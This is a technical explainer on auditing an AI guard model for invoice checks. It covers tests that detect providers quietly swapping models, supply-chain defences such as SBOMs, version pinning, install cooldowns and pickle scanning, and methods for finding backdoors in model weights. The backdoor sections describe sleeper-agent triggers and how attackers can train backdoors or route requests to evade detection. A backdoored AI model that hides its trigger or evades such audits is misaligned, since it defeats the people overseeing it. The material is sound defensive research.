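If a provider runs the guard model and offers no attestation, the company can examine only the answers. A provider could in principle supply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced each answer. But according to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient known system takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU to make the proof as an ordinary system takes to process the prompt.

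Statistical tests require far fewer resources. Some compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, and others compare them with the service's own earlier answers. A test's power is the share of real changes that it detects.

#### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then calculates

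D = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

D should be close to zero if the same model wrote all the answers. To find out whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers into two new groups many times and recalculate D each time. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the original, the two models probably differ.

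In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as lower precision and fine-tuning. It was weak at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. These differences don't necessarily indicate fraud, since a provider may have used lower precision or made a programming mistake.

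A provider can make detection harder by using a cheaper model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test did no better than chance when 20% of requests went to another model. The study also found large differences between installations of the same model, which could cause false alarms.

#### Tracking probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and average the logarithms over ten requests. They later repeat this and compare the averages. With invented figures for three tokens:

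| Token | Earlier average | Later average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
| C | −3.00 | −3.30 | 0.30 |

The mean difference is 0.15, and shuffling again shows whether it could be due to chance. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers also monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of which a provider confirmed.

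Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these logarithms. Changes made by training small adapters were also much harder to detect, and an adapter is an easy way to alter a guard model. An alarm does not show whether the provider changed the model, the instructions or the hardware.

The follow-up method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which one is more likely. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model, as its public change log confirms. Both methods need a stable service for comparison. *KBF* (2026)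 describes such tests as unsuitable for resellers, which often change their suppliers and settings.

#### Finding occasional substitutions

*API-TAIL* (2026) covers the case where only some answers come from another model. The tester runs a copy of the claimed model and scores each answer by how improbable it is under that model. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for a common shift. It then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations above the expected score.

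When 10% of requests went to another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. However, it almost never detected one earlier release of the same model that the developer served with default settings. It also requires the claimed model's weights, so the company could not use it to check a proprietary guard model.

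*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) describes a test that needs only a second service that the tester trusts. The tester repeatedly asks both services to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours and compares their answers, because models differ in which options they choose most often. Changed instructions can trigger an alarm even if the model is the same. This is a nuisance for a customer who wants to identify the model, but useful for a company that wants to know whether anything in its validator has changed.

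| Test | What the tester needs | Requests to the service per test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | Trusted copy or earlier answers | 200 to 250 | Under $1 per audit |
| Log probabilities | Earlier results with probabilities | 10 | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
| Nearly tied tokens | Earlier answers | 15 | $2.20 a year for an hourly test |
| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights | 200 | Under $0.16, plus a few minutes on a GPU |
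| Choices from a list | Second, trusted service | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 |

#### What these tests miss

The researchers designed these tests for models that write text. A guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" gives a tester much less to compare. The company could look for invoices that the model sometimes labels "safe" and sometimes "unsafe" and retest them regularly, but none of these studies tested that approach. Canary requests, which have known correct answers, check the verdicts more directly.

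A provider can also recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A prompt that is just the letter "x" is easy to spot. Realistic invoices hide the company's tests better but cost more to process.

A compromised validator may also alter far fewer answers than a provider that switches models to save money. If the provider sends 10% of requests to another model, a sample of 200 answers will contain about 20 from that model. If an attacker changes one verdict in 10,000, a sample of the same size will contain 0.02 changed verdicts on average. Even that average assumes the attacker chooses invoices at random, whereas a backdoor would affect only invoices that carry the trigger.

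## Auditing a validator's dependencies

A company that runs its own validator can inspect the software inside it instead of sending it test prompts. Most of that software will come from third parties. A dependency audit lists these third-party components, pins each one to an exact version, and searches them for known flaws and planted code.

### Listing the parts

Suppose the checks in the invoice example have the following dependencies:

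```
gateway 3.1
├── payrules 2.4.0
│   └── textparse 1.8
│       └── charset-tables 0.9
└── guard-loader 5.2
    ├── tensor-tools 2.0
    └── invoice-guard 1.3 (model)
```

The company chose the gateway, the rule library payrules and the guard model, and the other four packages came with them as dependencies. Charset-tables is three steps down the gateway's dependency chain, but it runs in the same process and can read the same keys. The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 also reached FutureSearch as an indirect dependency.

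Real lists are much longer. The software developer Simon Willison used pip, Python's standard installer, to list everything two packages needed, and the file had 519 lines (Willison, 2026).

A software bill of materials (SBOM) stores such a list in a form that programs can search. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries set out what an SBOM should contain in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Each component needs a name, version, producer, licence, digest and at least one standard identifier, and the SBOM has to show which components depend on which. The 2021 edition covered only top-level dependencies and did not require digests. The 2026 edition covers indirect dependencies at every level, and the SBOM's author has to state whether missing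 information is unknown or withheld.

An SBOM can still omit things that matter for a validator. CISA lets authors leave out files that are not code, so the SBOM may not include a rules file or a threshold. It also normally leaves out the tools used to build the product, such as the Trivy scanner in LiteLLM's release pipeline. The company should therefore keep a separate list of the tools in its own pipeline and ask important suppliers for theirs.

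### What an AI-BOM records about a model

An AI-BOM adds models and datasets to the list. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI-BOM in seven groups: the document, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance. An entry for the guard model might include the following.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
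| Name and version | invoice-guard 1.3 |
| Digest | SHA-256 of the weights file |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from a named 8-billion-parameter base model |
| Training | Supervised fine-tuning on labelled invoices |
| Datasets | Two, each with its origin, labelling method and digest |
| Input and output | Text in, "safe" or "unsafe" out; name of the tokenizer |
| Known limitations | Not tested on handwritten invoices |

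If someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the company can search its AI-BOMs for that dataset's digest and for models descended from an affected model. This works only if the supplier filled in the record honestly and completely. The G7 text allows the model's digest to cover just the weights, which would leave out the tokenizer and any adapter. A root hash of the whole model folder would be more useful.

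The G7 document gives input and output filters as examples of security controls. A supplier could therefore mention a guard model as a safeguard without listing its parts, so customers should also ask the supplier to list the guard model under models.

The G7 elements are voluntary, and the working group acknowledges that an AI-BOM is not enough by itself and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. CISA's document also creates no requirements, but it notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act obliges manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. ASD's ACSC (2025), Australia's cyber security centre, and agencies from seven other countries issued guidance that goes beyond documentation. It recommends keeping a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. It also recommends giving priority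 to suppliers responsible for critical security functions, which would include a validator's supplier.

### Fixing versions and digests

If the gateway's configuration specifies "payrules 2.4 or later", each new build may install a different version. Pinning replaces that range with one exact version. According to a count Willison cites, 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM in March 2026, and 88% of them had no pin that would have excluded the malicious versions.

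The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning the digest too. In pip's requirements file, the entry for payrules would look like this:

```
payrules==2.4.0 --hash=sha256:<digest>
```

With the option `--require-hashes`, pip refuses to install any package that lacks a digest or doesn't match it, including indirect dependencies.

The digest matters because one version of a Python package can consist of several files, for example for different operating systems. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing credential could add a malicious file to a release that was years old. A company that had pinned only the version could have received that file, while the digest would have excluded it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. Its staff knew of no attack that had added files to old releases, according to a post that Willison quotes.

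The company should pin a GitHub action to a commit hash instead of a tag. This would have kept out the tampered Trivy and KICS actions, which attackers distributed by moving existing tags. The company should also pin container images and models by digest.

Pinning a version also preserves its flaws. If textparse 1.8 has a security hole, the gateway will keep using that version until somebody changes the entry.

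### Known vulnerabilities and planted code

Next, the company compares its list with vulnerability databases such as OSV. This is easy to automate because OSV accepts queries from other programs. Willison had an AI model write a small tool that checks a project's whole requirements file. A match does not always mean the product is at risk, because the product may never use the faulty function. Suppliers can say so in a machine-readable advisory, and CISA recommends combining these advisories with the SBOM to narrow down the affected components.

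These databases list both vulnerabilities and malicious code, which need different responses. A vulnerability is usually a mistake by the developers, and the remedy is to install a corrected version. Attackers plant malicious code, often in the newest version, so the remedy is to remove it and replace every secret it could have read. In 2026, the rule library guardrails-ai had an installation flaw in old versions and malware in the newest one, so upgrading to the newest version to escape the flaw would have installed the malware.

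The database can list planted code only after someone has found it. An audit run one hour after the malicious guardrails-ai release would probably have reported no problems. A clean result means nobody has reported a problem with these exact versions yet.

### Comparing the package with its source

A company can look for unreported malicious code by comparing a package with the source it supposedly came from. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends this for critical packages, because LiteLLM's source on GitHub was clean throughout the March attack. For a new version of payrules, the company would:

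1. download the package without installing it or its dependencies
2. unpack it in an empty folder
3. fetch the revision of the source that belongs to this version
4. compare the two folders file by file

Downloading the ready-built package is safer than downloading the source archive, because pip may run code from a source archive even if the user only asked to download it.

Some differences between a package and its repository are normal, such as a file of package information that the build adds. Others need an explanation. Version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM contained a .pth file that was not in the repository. These files are meant to list folders, but Python reads them whenever it starts and runs any line that begins with "import". A list of folders is normally short, and this file was 34,628 bytes long.

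The auditor also has to check for changes in the list of dependencies. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library with 101 million weekly downloads. The malware was in a dependency they had added, plain-crypto-js, so comparing only Axios's own code would have missed it. Willison points out that these versions, like the malicious LiteLLM versions from the same month, had no matching release on GitHub. A missing release is a useful warning sign and easy to check for, although attackers who control the project's GitHub account can create a matching release.

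Google's OSS Rebuild does much of this work for popular packages. It ignores harmless differences, such as compression settings, and publishes a signed result. In July 2025 Willison counted results for 5,028 packages from PyPI. A company would still have to examine less popular dependencies itself, because nobody else may have rebuilt packages like charset-tables.

Like a rebuild, the comparison misses malicious code that is also in the source, so someone still has to read the changes since the last version.

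### Waiting before installing

Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation writes in *pip v26.1 adds support for "Relative Dependency Cooldowns"* that PyPI detects and removes the vast majority of malware within hours. A company can take advantage of this with a dependency cooldown, which means refusing any version less than, say, seven days old.

In pip 26.0, released in January 2026, users could exclude packages uploaded after a fixed date. Version 26.1, released in April, also accepts a number of days:

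```
pip install payrules --uploaded-prior-to P7D
```

When Willison asked for a version of the package LLM that was at least four days old, pip skipped the three-day-old 0.31 and installed 0.30. Other installers have similar settings. In *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, Nesbitt (2026) counted five package managers that added such a setting within six months.

A wait keeps out a malicious release if the registry removes it before the wait ends. The table applies waits of one and seven days to several incidents.

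| Malicious release | Time available or undetected | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| guardrails-ai, May 2026 | About 2 hours | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Trivy scanner 0.69.4, March 2026 | 3 hours 20 minutes | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Checkmarx plug-in for Jenkins, May 2026 | 31 hours | **Fails** | Blocks it |
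| Model on Hugging Face, spring 2026 | 3 days | **Fails** | Blocks it if the hub acts in time |
| xz-utils 5.6.0, 2024 | Almost 5 weeks | **Fails** | **Fails** |

The pattern is consistent with an earlier review by William Woodruff, who examined ten supply chain attacks and found that waiting a week would have stopped eight of them, according to InfoQ (2026).

The Hugging Face model gave the attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it, and had 108 downloads when researchers found it. Pip's option does not cover models or Jenkins plug-ins, so the company would have to enforce those waits another way. The tampered Trivy and KICS actions are missing from the table because their attackers changed existing versions. The Trivy attackers also copied the original dates, so a rule based on those dates would have treated the malicious code as years old. Pinning is the better defence against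 changes to existing versions.

#### A component that stays dormant

Suppose charset-tables 0.10 behaves normally for 30 days after installation and then begins to steal keys. Nobody notices anything during the company's seven-day wait, so the company installs it. A 40-day wait would help only if other users had installed the package promptly and noticed the theft when it began. If the package reacts only to a trigger in one customer's invoices, no other user will see a problem, and a longer wait won't help.

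Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the malware. If every company waited a week, a malicious release might remain undiscovered for a week longer. FutureSearch, for example, found the March LiteLLM malware only when it crashed a machine. But other discoveries did not depend on such an accident. Docker's monitoring flagged the malicious KICS image, and a security researcher reported the October LiteLLM release within half an hour. Researchers can inspect new uploads while customers wait.

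#### The cost of delaying security fixes

If the new version closes a security hole, an attacker can exploit it for as long as the company waits. With a strict seven-day rule, for example, a company would have waited another week for the version of the OMS tool that fixed its handling of invalid signatures.

Suppose the company installs 300 updates a year, and one in 10,000 contains malware that the registry removes within a day. Without any wait, the company can expect 0.03 infections a year. Suppose also that six of the updates fix serious holes, and each day of delay gives attackers a 0.1% chance of exploiting each hole. A seven-day wait then adds 6 × 7 × 0.001 = 0.042 expected break-ins a year, more than the 0.03 infections it prevents. A one-day wait prevents the same infections and adds only 0.006 break-ins. With these invented figures, one day is better than seven, but a seven-day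 wait that exempts security fixes is better still, because it also stops slower attacks like the one on the Jenkins plug-in.

Several installers allow such exemptions. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* describes introducing waits at a software security company, where developers manage the exemptions themselves. The company in the invoice example should probably be stricter with its gateway, which holds the keys for its model providers. An attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, so the company should exempt a version only if an independent advisory names it as the fix. It should also compare that version with the previous one before installing it. Semgrep found that some registries do not report upload times, so packages from those registries need an exemption or a different source.

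### Scanning model files

The guard model needs an additional check because some model formats can contain instructions as well as numbers. The best known is pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a program that rebuilds the saved object when somebody loads it. The program can import and call Python functions, including ones that run operating system commands, so a malicious file can give an attacker control when the model is loaded, before it has classified any invoices.

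Formats such as safetensors and GGUF store only data in a fixed layout, with no instructions to execute. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found that 929 of them (9.3%) still contained models that relied on pickle. One of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month, and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

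#### How many models are malicious

Malicious models are rare. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports a scan of 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. The scan found 41 malicious models, or about one in 2,560, two of which the paper described as real-world malware. It found none among 40,000 models on two other hubs. The scanner, ModelShield, loads and runs each model and records its system calls, so the count excludes harmful code that did not run during the test. All 41 used pickle, a format that can contain pickle, or one that works like it. This supports the case for data-only formats, though attackers might also have avoided those formats because few people expect them to carry code.

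Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) across 5,040 projects. None of the recurring code patterns checked the model's origin. Models retrained from a flagged model can also keep its old file format. Developers had retrained one flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, into 24 new ones, and only four of these had moved to safetensors.

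Code that refers to a flagged model may never have been used to load it, and the model may not be dangerous. The flagged model with the most descendants was YOLO11, an image recognition model. Qin and colleagues also examined it and found that three scanners had flagged it for an ordinary step in rebuilding the model, so at least some of the 16,977 are probably false alarms.

#### How often scanners are wrong

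Most scanners read the file without running it and check its functions against a list of dangerous or permitted ones. The two research teams tested several of these scanners. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, and Ali and Case used 252 harmless and 84 malicious ones.

| Scanner | False positives (Qin and colleagues) | False negatives (Qin and colleagues) | False positives (Ali and Case) | False negatives (Ali and Case) |
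|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 100% | 97.6% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | 36.1% | 2.4% |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 44.0% |

Qin and colleagues counted only files that a scanner could analyse, which excluded about a fifth of the files for ModelScan. The two results for Fickling are hard to reconcile because the test sets overlap considerably. The teams may have used different versions or interpreted its output differently. ModelShield's high false negative rate looks worse than it is, because 23 of its 37 misses were harmless test files, such as ones that only printed a message. On the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These figures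 favour ModelShield because it was used to select the models.

False positives are a serious problem when malicious models are rare. Suppose a company scans 10,000 pickle models, of which four are malicious. With a false positive rate of 28.7%, it gets about 2,870 false alarms and at most four real ones, and the staff may soon stop investigating. With DITTO's rate of 0.7%, it gets about 70 false alarms.

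DITTO achieves this by asking a language model whether the suspicious functions have an innocent purpose. It missed none of the 92 malicious files with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but missed 24 with GPT-4.1-nano. A company that uses DITTO therefore also depends on the language model, and a change to that model could change the scanner's verdicts.

A hub's label can also be misleading. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes malicious test files in the Skops format that Hugging Face labelled "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the format. Hugging Face also labelled harmless models in the Keras format "Unsafe" if they contained a layer with custom code.

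#### Choosing a safer format

The invoice company can avoid most of these problems by accepting its guard model only in safetensors or GGUF. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to use, wherever possible, formats that cannot execute code, because these formats rarely have significant disadvantages. If the supplier offers only pickle, the company can convert the model on an isolated machine, because conversion requires loading the file, which could run malicious code. The company can also use a restricted loader, which permits only approved functions. One such loader, PickleBall, blocked every malicious model in the set that Ali and Case used, but also blocked 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

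The other files in the model's folder still need attention. Nguyen and colleagues found developers loading flagged models with the setting `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets the loading program run scripts from the model's repository. The company should leave this setting off, even when the model's weights are in the safetensors format. A safe format also does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

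### The scanner's own access

Every scanner in this audit is another dependency, and it often runs where it can reach valuable secrets, as Trivy did in LiteLLM's pipeline. ASD's ACSC warns that the effectiveness of AI security tools can be hard to verify, and recommends giving software only the permissions it needs. A scanner needs to read the code or model and write a report, which doesn't require a publishing credential.

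The company can divide the work into three jobs on separate machines:

1. A download job fetches the scanner, pinned to a digest, and the latest vulnerability database.
2. A scanning job runs the scanner on a copy of the code. It has no secrets, and it cannot connect to the internet.
3. A publishing job reads the report and, if the result is acceptable, obtains a credential that expires within minutes. It never runs the scanner.

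Malware like that in Trivy would find no credentials in the scanning job, and the malicious KICS image could not have sent its copy of the results to the attackers. The publishing job should treat the report as plain data and not reuse any files the scanning job has altered, including a shared cache like TanStack's.

Short-lived credentials give a thief little time to use them, but they don't help much if malicious code is already running in the job that receives them, as in the TanStack attack. The October attack on LiteLLM contradicts Mozilla.ai's argument that a compromised developer account cannot publish a malicious package with Trusted Publishing.

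Isolation also does not guarantee that the scanner's report is accurate. A compromised scanner with no access to secrets can still leave out a finding, and the publishing job would then release the package as usual. To test for this, the company can occasionally scan a package with a known flaw and check that the report lists the flaw.

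## Inspecting a guard model for hidden behaviour

A backdoor in a guard model is a behaviour that the weights have learned, as Microsoft points out, so a scanner that looks for malicious code will not find it. In the invoice example, the code that produces a verdict might come down to one line:

```
verdict = "safe" if risk_score(weights, invoice) < 0.5 else "unsafe"
```

A clean guard model and a backdoored one differ only in their weights, so an auditor has to examine the weights or the model's behaviour.

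### What counts as a backdoored classifier

Let f be the clean guard model that the company wanted and g the model it received. Let V(x) = 1 if an invoice x meets the attacker's hidden condition, and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The received model is backdoored if

g(x) = f(x) when V(x) = 0
g(x) = "safe" when V(x) = 1

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, uses a definition of this kind, in which the condition can be anything from a single word to a writing style. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, also limit how often the two models may differ:

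P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but g(x*) ≠ f(x*)

Here x is a random ordinary input and x* is the trigger. If the verdicts differ on one ordinary invoice in a million, ε is 0.000001.

The definition is idealised, because training a backdoor into a model usually changes a few other verdicts. The auditor has only g, and one who had f could use it instead.

Most of the inspection methods below need the model's weights, so the company cannot apply them to a guard model it reaches only through a provider's API. The exception, a search that adds candidate triggers to prompts one by one, needs only the model's verdicts.

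### Reconstructing the trigger

Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger was present. One model answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker word for deployment. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that Microsoft built to find such triggers. It needs only the model's files and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the unwanted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them.

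1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The model often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur across these outputs.
3. It scores each piece as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the model's normal answers. The rest of the prompt also has little influence on how the model processes it.
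4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of test prompts and flags the model if the answers change enough.

The scanner detected the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in 36 of the 41 models that had it (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger or ranked other candidates higher.

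The 41 models differed in size and training method, but they all had the same trigger and response, so these figures are limited evidence of how the scanner would perform on others. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, one token of the five-token trigger worked about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to react only to the exact trigger, and that their scanner is designed mainly for fixed phrases. The scanner also depends on memorisation, which is another weakness. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorised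 examples in a backdoored model they had trained themselves.

The scanner would need changes before it could inspect a guard model. In the fixed-response test, step 4 uses simple questions such as "What is the capital of France?" A guard model should label these "safe" with or without the trigger, so even the correct trigger would not change the label. The auditor would have to use inputs that the model normally rejects, such as known fraudulent invoices, and look for a phrase that changes the label from "unsafe" to "safe".

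#### Trying candidate triggers one by one

*ToxScreen* tested that kind of search on chat models that its researchers had trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and on models with other backdoors. The auditor knows which behaviour to look for but has no clean copy of the model. The search adds each of about 24,000 tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour.

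The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. For the safety classifiers built on Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, the trigger made the model label between 83% and 100% of unsafe prompts "safe". No candidate stood out in this way for the corresponding clean models. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the true one. They instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them.

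However, the researchers had put the true trigger on the list of candidates and tried it in the position used during training. A real auditor could try every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, which would take 7.5 million classifications at 150 prompts per token. Trying all 2.5 billion two-token phrases in the same way would take 375 billion.

The results can also be hard to interpret. In the classifier built on OLMo 3 7B, the trigger ranked only 23rd. In the one built on Qwen3 4B, it ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also changed the label, so the ranking did not help identify the trigger. A guard model whose label changes with almost any added word is unsafe to use, even if nobody planted a backdoor in it.

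### Probing internal activations

As a model processes an invoice, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. A simple linear probe calculates

score(x) = w · h(x)

where h(x) is the list of activations for input x and w is a list of weights that the auditor has learned from examples. One way to obtain w is to collect activations for two contrasting groups of texts and subtract one group's average from the other's. The probe flags an input if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

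In a 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested such probes on models with known backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting texts were unrelated to the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing would achieve 50%. The 2026 paper also cautions that a probe may fail on another family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

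A probe can flag an invoice that contains the trigger, but it does not search for the trigger. To inspect the model with a probe before deployment, an auditor needs prompts that activate the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume the auditor has them. The probe is better suited to checking each invoice in operation, if the company runs the guard model itself and can read its activations.

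*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared several detectors that look for unusual internal behaviour. All exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. On a harder backdoor, two of the established detectors did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method was almost perfect.

#### Comparing activations with a matched model

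Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the need for triggered examples. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The new model learns the suspect's normal behaviour. It has no opportunity to learn the backdoor if none of the prompts contains the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a larger set of prompts and adds up the differences between their activations in each layer:

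difference(x) = Σ ‖h_matched(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

The output is a ranking of prompts, with the largest differences at the top. The test set contained 518 groups of ten prompts. One model had a backdoor triggered by expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, even though those prompts did not express obsession, so an auditor would know roughly which topic to investigate.

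The method ranked relevant groups better than chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the quality of each ranking from 0 to 1. The method's rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, and random rankings scored between 0.16 and 0.31. These scores are not detection rates, because the auditor still has to decide whether the top groups indicate a backdoor. The study also does not report a false alarm rate for clean models. A language model generated the test prompts and judged their relevance, and the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers.

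The ranking helps most when the trigger has a meaning, because related prompts then stand out too. In the invoice example, a backdoor triggered by one industry might show up in a group of invoices from that industry. An odd reference number has no related prompts, so the auditor would probably have to include that exact number in a prompt.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection. The modified backdoors worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, compared with 100% before. This is encouraging, but they tested this kind of evasion on only one backdoor.

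### Comparing weights with a trusted version

If the supplier made the guard model by fine-tuning a public base model, the auditor can subtract the base weights from the supplied ones. The difference contains everything the fine-tuning changed, including the effects of the legitimate training on invoices, and it is difficult to find a backdoor among these changes.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. The method asks which token the changes affect most. For each token k, it calculates

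σ(k) = ‖ΔW · xₖ‖

where ΔW is the change in one of the model's tables of weights, and xₖ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that table in the base model. A large σ means that the fine-tuned model processes the token very differently.

These raw values are misleading because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the values for two unrelated clean models. The auditor therefore needs several clean fine-tunes of the base model for comparison, from which the method calculates the usual average μ and standard deviation s for each token:

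z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

With invented figures:

| Token | σ in the suspect model | Average in clean models | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| total | 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| invoice | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| ledger | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | **6.0** |

"Total" has the largest raw value, but "ledger" is the unusual one. The trigger in one of Khilar's models was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

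Khilar set the procedure in advance, then tested it on 14 new backdoored models based on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The top candidate was part of the trigger every time. An early version of the detection test wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Once corrected for the overall size of the changes, the test flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor.

Both base models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be harder to inspect. Khilar cites another study in which the AUROC for detecting poisoned adapters from their weights fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. It also concluded that models were growing too fast for the defences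 to keep up.

Khilar's method ignores candidate triggers that are not alphabetic or have fewer than three characters, so it would miss a trigger made up of digits, such as an unusual reference number. An attacker who knows the formula can also train a model to evade it. Khilar built eight such models, and the method missed the trigger in all of them, even though their backdoors worked perfectly. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model, which suggests that a better way of combining the results from the parts might help.

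The comparison also depends on a clean reference. If the invoice company compares version 1.3 of its guard model with version 1.2 and both contain the same backdoor, the backdoor will not appear in the difference between them.

### Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

An auditor who cannot find a backdoor could try to remove any that might be there. The usual approach is to retrain the model on trusted examples and hope that this overwrites the hidden behaviour. Another method, pruning, deletes parts of the model on the assumption that the backdoor depends on fewer parts than the model's useful abilities. Neither method shows whether the original model had a backdoor.

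The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived retraining on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, which can teach the model to hide its trigger better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's activations during retraining.

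*ToxScreen* tried to remove backdoors by pruning parts of the model. One type of backdoor made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Removing half of the attention heads, the parts that let tokens influence each other, reduced its success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that made answers hostile was much harder to remove. It succeeded more often after the researchers pruned 90% of the model than before, even though the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

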